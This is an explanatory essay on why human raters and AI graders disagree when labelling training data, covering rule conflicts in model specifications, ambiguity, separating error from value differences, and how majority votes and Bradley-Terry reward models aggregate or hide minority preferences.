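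When principles conflicted, raters in Anthropic's data gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, but they didn't put any principle first every time. They gave low priority to being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech, which fits a dataset about avoiding harm.

Buyl and colleagues then ranked the principles for each decider and counted how many pairs of principles two deciders would put in opposite orders. Two random rankings would differ on about half of the pairs. Compared with the raters of Anthropic's data, GPT-4o differed on 35%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 37% and DeepSeek-V3 on 53%. Reward models they trained on those raters' choices differed on only 14% and 21%. Replacing raters with an off-the-shelf AI grader can therefore change which principles take priority, even if the list of principles stays the same.

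Adding principles to the list or making them more specific may not reduce indeterminacy, the share of cases in which the rules don't require a particular answer. A new principle gives guidance on some pairs that the others didn't cover, but it also creates conflicts. Making the principles more specific removes some conflicts but leaves more pairs that none of them covers.

### The same rule in a longer list

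A longer list can also change how an AI grader applies each rule. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simplified version of 57 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. In one conversation, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a ten-year-old, and the chatbot replied that it was generally considered safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it was given only a rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when it was given all 57 rules, including that one.

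Liao and colleagues had six AI graders judge 500 conversations both ways, five times each. Depending on the grader, 65% to 79% of the rules had a significantly different violation rate when they appeared in the full list, and the rate was almost always lower. Many of the largest changes were in rules about style, such as being concise, creative or warm. But all six graders also became less likely to find violations of a safety rule against pursuing goals the model wasn't given.

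Some of this leniency may come from reading the rules well. Courts read a statute as a whole and try to make its provisions fit together. Similarly, an answer that looks too long under a rule about being concise may be fine once the grader knows that another rule asks for thoroughness. Liao and colleagues object that the grader balances the rules implicitly, so a rule the developer considers absolute can become one consideration among many without anyone noticing.

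They also compared each grader's verdict on the whole list with its verdicts on the single rules. An answer that breaks any one rule breaks the list, so the overall verdict should match the worst of the single-rule verdicts. It didn't match in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when the list had two rules, and in 40% to 80% when it had all 57.

Chance could produce part of that increase. Suppose that a grader wrongly reports a violation 2% of the time whenever it checks a single rule, and that these mistakes are independent. After two checks, it has reported at least one violation in about 4% of faultless conversations. After 57 checks, the figure is

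$$1 - 0.98^{57} \approx 68\%$$

A single verdict on the whole list doesn't accumulate false alarms in this way, so the lower violation rates for individual rules are better evidence that the list changes how graders read them. When graders had to give a verdict on every rule before their overall verdict, the overall verdict almost always matched the individual ones. This is also evidence of a change in reading, because it shows that graders were not simply combining their own findings badly. (When several graders vote on each criterion separately, the combined verdicts can also contradict each other.) None of this shows which reading is correct, because the Model Spec has no answer key.

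Liao and colleagues tried three ways to reduce inconsistency. The cheapest, requiring graders to give a verdict on every rule first, reduced it for three graders, including GPT-5.6 Luna, but increased it for two, including Claude Haiku 5.5.

Training had a larger effect. Liao and colleagues rewarded one grader, Gemma 4, when its verdict on the full list of rules matched what its verdicts on the single rules implied. On new conversations, inconsistency fell from 71% to 38%. The training changed 36% of the verdicts on the full list but under 4% of those on single rules, so Gemma 4 mostly learned to judge the list as strictly as it already judged the rules one by one. They say that training it in the opposite direction would have been equally valid. A developer therefore has to choose between a strict and a lenient reading for reasons other than consistency.

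The last remedy was to change the list of rules but not the grader. Gemma 4, which was also the grader, revised the rules and, in a separate role, searched for conversations on which the new version was still ambiguous. The two best revisions made 18% and 21% of new conversations consistent, and made 4% inconsistent. Both added rules about the other rules, including an explicit order of priority and some exemptions, so graders would not have to invent their own priorities. But a model chose these priorities, and Liao and colleagues say that people should check any list produced this way.

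### Should an AI grader settle what a word means?

Most of these experiments treat disagreement between graders as a fault. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) object to this in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*. They argue that if, in 85% of conversations, graders disagree about whether an answer shows a desire for humanity's benefit, the reason may be that reasonable people disagree about what benefits humanity. Rewriting the rule until the graders agree hides that disagreement. Gur-Arieh and colleagues would worry even more if the graders had agreed from the start, because a contested reading would then look like the only possible one.

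They use "ambiguity collapse" for cases in which a model is given a term with several legitimate meanings and picks one, without the discussion people would normally have to settle it. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue to comply with a law against books that depict "sex acts". The Bible is a borderline case under that law, but a plain yes or no from ChatGPT doesn't show that. In an insurance dispute, the American judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping". The answer was a confident yes, though other prompts produced an equally confident no. A judge who reached either conclusion without ChatGPT would have to explain why one meaning was better than the others, and the losing side could challenge that explanation on appeal.

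More detail helps with some of these terms. A definition can specify whether "harmful" covers distress as well as physical injury. But if distress counts, a grader still has to decide how much is enough. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the first problem ambiguity and the second vagueness, and definitions do much less to reduce vagueness. OpenAI's rubric for political bias in ChatGPT is quite detailed, yet it relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "valid justification", which people with different politics understand differently.

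There is still a good case for applying rules predictably, because people who have to follow a rule need to know what it requires. American courts can strike down laws too vague to guide behaviour, partly because, as He and colleagues note, officials could enforce such laws arbitrarily. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report a related argument from some scholars who want judges to use language models. These scholars argue that a model might come closer than a judge's intuition to what most readers take a word to mean, and that it would make it harder for judges to pick whichever dictionary suits them. Consistency also matters to chatbot users, since it seems unfair for the same request to succeed or fail depending on which reading of a rule a grader happened to adopt during training.

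The two positions are easier to reconcile than they appear. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to choose one meaning to be useful. They object mainly when nobody can see or contest the choice. A developer could publish its definition of "harmful" and the reasons for it, and graders could then apply that definition as predictably as they can. Whatever their faults, the sentencing guidelines were public, so judges, scholars and members of Congress could read the table and argue about it.

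Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation system that handles borderline cases by having a model apply several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the case goes to the people who wrote the policy, who can decide it and clarify the text. But the system can only catch cases where rewording the policy changes the verdict. On the "covert" requests for help with research misconduct, two AI graders agreed with each other far more often than with the human majority. If a model is just as consistent across paraphrases, the people who wrote the policy will never see the case.

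## How can error be told apart from a difference in values?

When graders disagree on a case, the people who wrote the policy need to know whether a grader made a mistake or the graders weigh the answer's merits differently. The labels alone don't show which. Overall flagging rates reveal even less about individual cases, but Fischman showed that they rule out some combinations of error and indeterminacy.

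### How much error do the rates imply?

Suppose seven raters with equal workloads check comparable answers for harmful content. They flag 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 50% and 60% of them, the same rates as the judges in Fischman's imaginary court. If every answer has one right label, most of these raters must be making mistakes. If 30% of the answers should be flagged, the rater who flags 10% wrongly passes at least 20 answers in every 100, and the rater who flags 60% wrongly flags at least 30. The average error rate across all seven is at least 12.9%. That minimum would be higher if the correct rate were anything other than 30%, because 30% is the median of the seven rates and the median has the smallest total distance from them.

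Now suppose that the policy leaves some answers open. Let $L$ be the share that a rater must flag and $I$ the share for which either label is acceptable. A rater who flags a share $r$ might make no mistakes at all if $r$ lies between $L$ and $L + I$. Outside that range, the rater's error is at least

$$e(r) = \max(L - r,\, 0) + \max(r - L - I,\, 0)$$

Nobody knows $L$, so Fischman uses the value that minimizes the average error. The table gives the least possible error for each rater, in percentage points.

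| Assumption | 10% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 35% | 50% | 60% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answers open, 30% must be flagged | 20 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 20 | 30 | 12.9 |
| 25% open, 20% must be flagged | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 4.3 |
| 50% open, 10% must be flagged | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rates fit both the belief that every case has a right answer, which Dworkin held, and the belief that these raters never err. The first implies an error rate of at least 12.9%, and the second implies that the policy leaves at least half of the answers open. Raising the assumed share of open answers from zero to 25% removes two thirds of the implied error, and raising it to 50% removes the rest.

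Fischman's estimate of the error rate for Chinese asylum claims in New York depends on how many of the claims had more than one legally acceptable result. The estimate is 20% if none did, 10% if a fifth did, and zero only if 84% did. Few lawyers would say that the law allows either result in 84% of asylum claims, so some of the decisions were probably wrong.

All of these figures are minimums. If all seven raters flagged 30% of the answers, the formula would imply no error even if they had all flagged the wrong ones. Raters may also decide an open case by habit or mood rather than by their values.

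The right remedy for a disagreement depends on whether it comes from error or from indeterminacy in the law. Reformers have proposed better training for immigration judges and closer review on appeal, which should reduce error in claims that have a right answer. Fischman points out that when the law allows more than one answer, it is less obvious why an appeal judge's choice should replace the first judge's.

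### Skill and preference among radiologists

David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu made more progress in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (2022), because they could discover some of the mistakes afterwards. They studied radiologists who read chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia at US veterans' hospitals. X-rays are assigned to radiologists in a way that is close to random, yet some radiologists diagnose pneumonia far more often than others. Those who do might be more worried about missing a case, or worse at telling sick lungs from healthy ones.

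In the model, patient $i$ has some true degree of illness $\nu_i$, but radiologist $j$ sees only an imperfect signal of it, $w_{ij}$. The radiologist diagnoses pneumonia if

$$w_{ij} > \tau_j, \qquad \text{where } \operatorname{corr}(w_{ij}, \nu_i) = \alpha_j$$

A radiologist's skill, $\alpha_j$, is the correlation between signal and illness. The threshold $\tau_j$ depends partly on preference, meaning how much worse the radiologist thinks it is to miss a case than to raise a false alarm.

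In this invented example, three radiologists each read 1,000 X-rays, and 100 of each radiologist's patients have pneumonia.

| Radiologist | Diagnoses | Correct | False alarms | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 80 | 70 | 20 |
| B | 250 | 90 | 160 | 10 |
| C | 250 | 70 | 180 | 30 |

B could be as skilled as A but more afraid of missing a case. That fear can't explain C's results, because C raises more false alarms than A and also misses more cases. If A only lowered the threshold for flagging a case, A would still catch the same 80 patients and might catch a few more.

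To find missed cases, Chan and colleagues looked for patients who went home without a diagnosis and came back with pneumonia within ten days. Radiologists who diagnosed more cases also tended to miss more, so preference alone couldn't explain the differences. Variation in skill explained an estimated 39% of the variation in diagnoses. Skill and preference also interact, so the other 61% isn't simply preference. Radiologists generally think a miss is worse than a false alarm, so a less skilled one has good reason to set a lower threshold for diagnosis.

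A much smaller study, *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound*, found a similar pattern among six examiners who looked for malignancy in a salivary gland. It measured skill by $d'$, which is zero for someone who can't tell malignant cases from benign ones. The best examiner scored 2.52. The two weakest, who scored 0.97 and 0.83, were also the only ones who leaned towards calling cases malignant.

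Preference data usually lack a later outcome, like the patient's return, that would show whether answer A served the user better than answer B. There are exceptions, such as code that fails its tests, and a developer could use them to measure raters' skill. But a rater who is good at finding bugs may be no better than anyone else at judging whether a reply to a grieving user is kind.

### When nobody knows the right answer

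Norris also had no later evidence of whether refugee claims in Canada were valid, so used a second judge's decision instead. An equally strict colleague would have rejected 58% of the claims that the average judge approved. Norris suggests that this was due more to mistakes in assessing cases than to ideology. Judges became more consistent with experience, especially in their first year, and those with less than five years' experience were less consistent when their workload was heavy.

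A heavy workload is no reason for a judge to change their view of what refugee law requires, so the part of the disagreement linked to workload looks like mistakes. The effect of experience is harder to interpret, because new judges may learn to assess claims better or may learn what their colleagues usually decide.

Even when each case was decided only once, records can sometimes show that deciders differ in more than severity, but not why. If a strict judge detains everyone a lenient judge would detain and others too, then the share of defendants who are both detained and later convicted, for example, can't be lower for the strict judge. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) turns this reasoning into a statistical test that uses all the relevant information in such records. Records from robbery, drug selling and drug possession cases failed the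 test. The judges may have ranked defendants differently because of skill or values, or they may have affected defendants' futures through something other than detention, such as fines.

### Five tests for a labelling project

A labelling project can go back to the people who disagreed, which courts rarely can do. The table lists the expected results of five tests for each cause of disagreement.

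| Test | A slip | Missing facts or skill | Different values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the item later | Label often changes | Label may stay the same | Label stays the same |
| Give more time or facts | More time helps | More facts help | Split remains |
| Ask for reasons | Rater withdraws the label | Reason contains a mistake | Reasons share the facts but rank aims differently |
| Let raters discuss and revise | They soon agree | They agree once someone supplies the fact | Split remains, or they compromise |
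| Compare groups of raters | No pattern | Split follows training or expertise | Split follows outlook or background |

### Repeating the item

Projects already use repeated items to decide which labels to trust. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested AI models only on pairs where people had a strong preference, because people often failed to repeat slight preferences when asked again. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) asked people which actions a robot should take in various scenes. It showed everyone the same 20 scenes twice and gave more weight to those who repeated their choices.

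Weights like these can favor one point of view. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from a dataset on harmful prompts, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent raters were also harsher, so the filter may have removed a more permissive point of view as well as careless ratings. A project couldn't avoid this problem by recruiting differently, because raters' demographics, politics and psychology barely predicted their consistency.

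Someone who labels a case the same way every time can still be making a mistake, such as consistently misreading the instructions. *Idiosyncratic biases in the perception of medical images* found that radiologists have their own perceptual biases and are more consistent with themselves than with one another. A radiologist's consistent disagreement with colleagues can therefore come from distorted perception rather than different values.

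Having raters score the same item twice can rule out passing slips as the cause of their disagreement, but it can't show that the remaining disagreement is about values. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, raters scored how similar two answers were and repeated their scores almost exactly when asked again. Between different raters, however, the scores had a correlation of 0.69 for similarity of form and only 0.45 for similarity of meaning. Values hardly affect such a judgment, so the raters probably had different but settled ideas of what makes two meanings alike.

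### Giving more time or more facts

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, tried to match the remedy to the cause of disagreement. People rated the similarity of word pairs and the toxicity of online comments, using a tool that recorded how unsure each person was and how far apart their ratings were. Chen and Zhang added context where individuals were unsure, and had a group discuss the case and write a guideline where people were confident but disagreed.

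| Remedy | What it reduced in the worst tenth of cases | Word pairs | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| More context | Individual uncertainty | 21.4% | 25.7% |
| Guidelines from discussion | Disagreement | 22.2% | 11.2% |

Adding context to every case, however, raised disagreement slightly, by 2.1% for word pairs and 3.5% for comments, much as Kahneman and colleagues predicted for judges. A project that copies this method should also have people rate some of the most disputed cases again without any help, because some cases show high disagreement the first time only by chance and will improve anyway.

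More information may help less skilled people most. In *Diagnostic Utility of Serial Radiography in Foot Osteomyelitis in People With Diabetes*, doctors looked for bone infection in X-rays of feet. Non-radiologists did worse than radiologists with the first image and gained more from seeing later ones, perhaps because the later signs were more obvious. Part of the gap between the two groups therefore came from what they could see in a difficult image.

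A project can also easily test the effect of time limits by giving raters twice as long on a random sample of answers. If they disagree less on that sample, the usual limit was causing some of the disagreement.

### Asking for reasons

Of the published examples, *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) separates slips from real differences most carefully. Four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each. At least a month later, they saw all the explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if the person who chose it no longer accepted any explanation for it.

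One pair consisted of the statement that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece and the claim that they can cost as much as $5. One person had judged that the statement supported the claim, one that it contradicted the claim, and two that it did neither. A month later, the first two both rejected their own explanations. A low minimum price doesn't determine the maximum, so "neither" was the only label left.

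| | Different labels per pair | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Before checking | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| After authors checked their own labels | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| After the other three checked them | 1.28 | 0.69 |

The middle row is the best evidence. People withdrew 221 of their 1,933 explanations, and agreement rose, but the average sentence pair still had 1.5 labels that somebody stood by. The last row is weaker evidence because it drops explanations that most of the other raters had rejected, and removing unpopular labels raises agreement whether or not they were wrong. People had already disagreed about all of the sentence pairs in an earlier project, so the figures don't show how common either kind of disagreement is.

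The raters wrote their explanations while choosing their labels, so they were somewhat less likely to invent reasons afterwards, as Wu's participants did. But a rater who withdrew a label may have been persuaded by someone else's explanation rather than have made a mistake.

Raters' reasons can also show that disagreements in one dataset have several causes. For *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), five researchers rated how demanding 900 test items were, three per item, and then met to discuss the largest differences. Some had misread a word, often because English wasn't their main language. Some lacked the knowledge to judge a hard item, and some differed for cultural reasons. A few couldn't explain their ratings and may have been tired.

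### Letting raters discuss and revise

Discussion can greatly improve accuracy on questions with a known answer. In *Cicero* (2018), online workers argued with one another over several turns, and their accuracy on a word-association task rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. When there is no answer to check against, some disagreements remain after discussion. In *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (2026), two clinicians rated the severity of passages and discussed those where their ratings differed by more than one point. They resolved most of these disagreements but kept their views on a few passages, for which the study recorded the average of the two ratings.

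In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues compared an objective task with a subjective one. Whether workers could resolve a case depended on why and how strongly they had disagreed, but also on how much and how well they discussed it. Disagreement that remains after a short, poor discussion is therefore weak evidence that people's values differ.

People may also agree because they give in. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* notes that people who repeatedly share opinions about a matter of fact can follow one another to a wrong answer. For *DeliChess* (2026), trainees labelled messages from discussions of chess puzzles, then revised their labels after seeing the project's reference labels. Their average agreement with the reference labels rose from 65.4% to 92.3%. *DeliChess* warns that the second figure shows how trainees responded to the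 reference labels, not how often they would agree independently.

A project can check for conformity by having raters label a similar case alone after the discussion. A rater who was persuaded should apply the new argument, while one who gave in to end the discussion will probably go back to the old label. It also helps to record who changed their label, because if the majority wins every time, raters may be responding more to being outnumbered than to the arguments.

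Raters who discuss only the cases they disagree on will miss the mistakes they share. In *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), two people labelled 1,000 Arabic posts related to anxiety and disagreed on 489. Two reviewers then checked every post against the guidelines. They changed 120 of the 511 labels on which the first two had agreed, or 23.5%. The reviewers could have influenced each other too, since one proposed each label and the other checked it.

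### Looking for stable groups

If people with the same background or outlook keep taking the same side, random error is an unlikely explanation. DICES, the dataset of safety ratings, contains such splits between demographic groups. But these disagreements may not come from values, because members of a group can also share a gap in their knowledge or a way of reading the instructions. Patent examiners hired in different years, for instance, may decide differently because of their training.

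It therefore makes sense to clarify the instructions before comparing groups. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 trial items to find gaps in its guidelines, revised them, and then had five people label each item. All five gave different labels only about 1% of the time, which the paper takes as a sign that the remaining disagreement doesn't come from unclear rules. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because five people choosing at random among five labels would all differ less than 4% of the time. Also, if a rule has two plausible readings, raters will split into two groups rather than choose five different labels.

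A better version of the test would show both camps the two readings and ask each camp to apply the other's. If each camp then produces the other's labels, they understand the case the same way and disagree about which reading is right.

### Where does fact end and value begin?

All of these tests assume that disagreements about facts are separate from disagreements about values, but many disagreements involve both. An American asylum applicant must have a "well-founded fear of persecution". Judges may differ over whether the applicant is telling the truth, how likely persecution is, and how likely it must be for the fear to count as well founded. The first two questions are factual, though often unanswerable. The third is about what the law requires, and a judge's answer may depend on how bad the judge thinks it is to deport someone who turns out to be in danger. Fischman's error rate has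 to cover disagreements over all three questions.

Projects sometimes separate error from legitimate disagreement by definition. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters out logically inconsistent labels as errors and keeps other differences as legitimate disagreement. Legitimate disagreement here means that raters agree on which answer is better but not on how good each one is, as when one rates the pair "good" and "normal" and another rates it "good" and "bad". This definition is convenient for training a model, but it doesn't count a rater's sincere preference for the other answer as legitimate.

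What looks like a difference in values can also turn out to be a factual disagreement as people learn more. Chen and Zhang mention a common criticism of attempts to separate reducible from irreducible uncertainty, which is that disagreement may look permanent only until somebody discovers the factor behind it. Suppose two raters disagree about whether a chatbot should answer a question about mixing two drugs. They may disagree about what users will do, even though they seem to rank safety and freedom differently. One may expect a user who gets no answer to give up the idea, while the other expects the user to take the drugs anyway and guess the dose. A study of users could settle that. If both raters accepted the study's result and still chose different labels, a difference in values would be a much more likely explanation.

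## Does combining many labels remove disagreement or hide it?

Developers can't commission a user study for every disputed label. Instead, they usually have several raters or AI graders label the same answer, then combine the labels into one using a majority vote, an average or a fitted model. This aggregation can remove a lot of error, but it can also hide a lasting difference in values behind a single label that looks certain.

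### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose an answer deserves 60 points out of 100, and each rater typically misses that by 20 points, as often too high as too low. If the mistakes are independent, meaning that knowing one rater's mistake doesn't help predict another's, they partly cancel when the project averages the scores. The typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of raters, to 10 points with four raters and 5 points with sixteen.

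Majority votes have a similar advantage, which the French mathematician Condorcet demonstrated in 1785. Kornhauser and Sager (1986), in *Unpacking the Court*, use Condorcet's theorem to explain why appeal courts have several judges. In its simplest form, the theorem assumes that a case has two possible outcomes, that all the judges are equally likely to choose the right one, that this likelihood is above one half, that the majority decides, and that the judges decide independently. Each vote is then like drawing a marble from a bag and putting it back, with white marbles for right decisions and blue ones for wrong decisions. If most of the marbles in the bag are white, more draws make it more likely that most of the drawn marbles are white too. For an odd number $n$ of voters who are each right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

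$$P_{\text{majority}} = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

| Each voter is right | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 9 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 90% | 98% |
| 55% | 57% | 62% | 69% |
| 40% | 35% | 27% | 15% |

Voters who are usually wrong do even worse as a group, as the last row shows. The judges needn't be equally skilled, as long as their average chance of being right is above one half. The independence assumption is harder to relax, and it may not hold for judges on a panel, because they talk to one another. Kornhauser and Sager think discussion helps on balance, since missing a good argument is a bigger danger than hearing a bad one, but they admit they can't prove it.

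The choice of voting rule affects which mistakes are more common. If reversing a decision takes four of five appeal judges instead of a simple majority, the court will let more wrong decisions stand but overturn fewer right ones. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) shows the same trade-off with AI classifiers that picked out members of the public among the speakers at city council meetings. When two classifiers had to agree, 93.0% of the speakers they picked were members of the public. Accepting a yes from either of two classifiers found 85.4% of the public speakers, the highest share of any method. A project that screens for harmful answers has to make a similar choice. Even when every case has a right answer, choosing the rule can require a value judgment, such as how much worse it is to miss a harmful answer than to block a harmless one.

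### Shared mistakes don't cancel

Raters who learned from the same instructions, or AI models that learned from similar text, often make the same mistakes. Let each label have variance $\sigma^2$, and let $r$ be the correlation between any two labels' errors. The variance of the sum of $n$ errors consists of $n$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $r\sigma^2$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average:

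$$\sigma^2\left[r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right]$$

More labels shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged. The variance of an average of independent labels would be $\sigma^2/n$, so the correlated labels are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, five graders are worth about 2.3 independent ones and a hundred are worth about 3.3.

| Correlation | 5 graders are worth | 20 graders | 100 graders | No number can exceed |
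|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | – |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.56 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The last row uses the correlation between leading models' errors from the study by Hossain and colleagues. The formula covers only variation around the graders' shared average, so it leaves out any severity they all have in common.

In Kohli's study, the errors of nine AI graders had an average correlation of 0.39. If the errors had been independent, the graders' majority vote should have been right about 94% of the time on the main dataset. It was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than the best single grader (71.8%). On two other datasets, the best grader beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Majority voting still has some practical value, because a project that doesn't know the right answers can't easily tell which grader is best. Weighting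 the graders by accuracy, or using a statistical model of their errors, closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority's actual accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent graders.

Majority voting made the council-meeting classifiers slightly more accurate. Three versions, all based on the same AI model, were right 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time.

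How much a panel is worth also depends on its purpose. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models label sentence pairs that many people had already labelled. For picking the single reference label, the panel was worth about two independent votes. It reproduced the full split among people, such as 60% for one label, 30% for another and 10% for a third, about as closely as two to four randomly chosen people. Adding more models of the same kind would hardly have helped, because the 32 were already at 94% to 96% of the estimated limit.

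### The same arithmetic applied to a minority view

The bottom row of the voting table also applies when raters disagree rather than make mistakes. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, 40% prefer B, and all of them have thought about it and would choose the same way again. If one randomly chosen rater labels each pair of this kind, about 40% of the records will favour B. That share falls to 35% if three raters vote on each pair, 27% with nine raters, and 15% with 25. Combining more votes per pair therefore leaves less of the minority view in the training data. This would be an improvement if the 40% had chosen B by mistake, but here the labels have become more uniform without becoming more accurate.

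An average hides less disagreement than a majority vote does, because it records that 60% of raters chose A, not just that A won. Adding raters makes that percentage more precise but doesn't reduce the disagreement itself. With 10 raters, the figure would typically be off by about 15 percentage points, and with 1,000 by about 1.5.

### How a reward model counts votes

Developers who skip the vote and train a reward model on every rater's choices still combine the raters' views, because the model gives each answer one score. Suppose raters compare three answers, and 60% rank them A, B, C while 40% rank them B, C, A. They see every pair equally often and make no mistakes.

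| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

A clear majority of raters prefer A to each of the other answers. Yet when the project fits the Bradley-Terry formula to these choices, B gets the highest score. The fitted scores imply that a rater would prefer B to A about 58% of the time, although only 40% of raters do. Collecting many more comparisons wouldn't change this.

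The scores that fit best are those for which each answer's predicted average win rate equals its recorded one:

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a - r_b)}} = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b) \quad \text{for every answer } a$$

A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must rank the answers by their recorded win rates. A voting rule called the Borda count would give the same order. With three answers, it gives two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for last. From 100 raters' ballots, B would get 140 points, A 120 and C 40.

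*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the rater is, what day it is or which instructions the rater had. The paper proves that a reward model fitted to data with hidden context ranks answers by Borda count, provided that the data is unlimited and covers all pairs equally often, and that the model can give any answer any score.

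Real projects don't meet these conditions exactly, and the result depends on them. In the example, A would win if the project compared A with B three times as often as each of the other pairs, or if it dropped C, which nobody ranks first. Many preference datasets have only two answers per prompt, and with two answers the Borda winner is also the majority winner. But a reward model learns from comparisons across many prompts which kinds of answer tend to win, so it can still favour a kind that would lose a direct vote.

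B is a defensible choice because nobody ranks it last, while 40% of raters rank A last. A committee might well pick B as a compromise. But in the example nobody made that decision, and a developer who saw only the scores would probably assume that most raters preferred B.

### What comparisons leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. When the company trains the chatbot on its customers' choices, it learns to mention the grant less.

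Suppose 80% of the students have high incomes and each loses one point of benefit by reading about the grant, while each low-income student gains ten. Mentioning the grant then produces an average gain of −0.8 + 2, or 1.2 points per student. But four out of five comparisons favor the answer without the grant, so the reward model learns to leave it out. If low-income students gained only two points each, the average would be −0.4 and leaving out the grant would be better overall. The recorded choices would be identical in both cases, because a comparison shows which answer somebody prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that for this reason no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

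They also show that a reward model does rank answers by their average benefit if the hidden context affects every answer in the same way, like random noise with the same spread. Ordinary slips may come close to this, so a reward model can learn well from raters who are careless but otherwise similar. The Pell Grant example doesn't fit, because one group gains far more from the information than the other loses. However, Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that a system that counted strength of feeling could end up serving whoever has the most extreme preferences.

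Borda counts also give raters a reason to misreport their views. In the earlier example, the 60% who favour A could claim to prefer C to B. B's average win rate would then fall from 70% to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would win with 60%. One rater among thousands would have almost no effect on the result, but an organised group might change it.

Hidden context can also come from a project's own instructions. For one of Anthropic's datasets, some raters were asked to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each group's choices and a third on both. They tested whether the models scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to trick chatbots into misbehaving.

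| Trained on | Prefers the harmful answer | Matches raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness choices | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness choices | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model is a compromise that neither group of raters intended. It kept most of its skill at judging helpfulness but preferred the harmful answer about seven times as often as the model trained only on harmlessness.

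### An answer can pass every criterion and still fail

Rubrics raise a further problem, because a project can combine its graders' verdicts either on each criterion or on the whole answer. Suppose three graders assess an answer that passes only if it is both accurate and safe.

| Grader | Accurate? | Safe? | Passes overall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | No | Yes | No |
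| Third | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The answer passes if the graders vote on each criterion, and it fails if they vote on the result. Every grader has applied the rubric correctly to their own findings. If there are three criteria and each grader thinks the answer fails a different one, every criterion passes by two votes to one, even though all three graders would fail the answer.

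Kornhauser and Sager discovered this problem in appeal courts and named it the doctrinal paradox. In *The Many as One* (2004), they illustrate it with three judges who must decide whether a valid contract existed and whether somebody broke it. A majority says yes to each question, but a majority also finds for the defendant. Christian List and Philip Pettit later turned the paradox into a general impossibility theorem, as *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) recounts. Roughly, no voting method that treats all voters and all questions alike can guarantee consistent collective answers to connected questions.

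When people express preferences, Kornhauser and Sager think the vote on the overall result should count. For example, three friends are choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia thinks the bistro has better food, and Lisa thinks the rib restaurant does. Jane agrees with Lisa about the food but prefers the bistro because it is around the corner. If the friends voted on reasons, they would decide that food matters most and that the ribs are better, so they would go to the rib restaurant. But two of the three prefer the bistro, so they should go there. A rater who only says which answer they like better is in much the same position as these friends.

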